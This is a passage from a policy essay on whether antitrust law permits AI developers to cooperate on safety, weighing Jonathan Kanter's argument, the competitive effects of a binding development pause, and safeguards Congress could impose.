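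Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division under Joe Biden, argues that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. His argument is convincing for exchanging technical warnings and for most joint testing, but not for a binding pause, which may be the only form of cooperation that removes the pressure to race. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing principles were good enough for such a pause.

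The criticism that safety proposals protect large developers from competition applies to some proposals more than others. A compulsory standard that costs $50 million to meet could keep start-ups out of the market. A pause that binds only the four largest developers would give smaller and foreign rivals time to catch up, which is why Anthropic warns that a slowdown could help the least cautious companies. Customers would still be worse off if those rivals could not offer equally good products. Congress could guard against both problems by having an outside body decide when a pause starts and ends, forbidding participants from discussing prices or customers, and leaving other developers free to compete.
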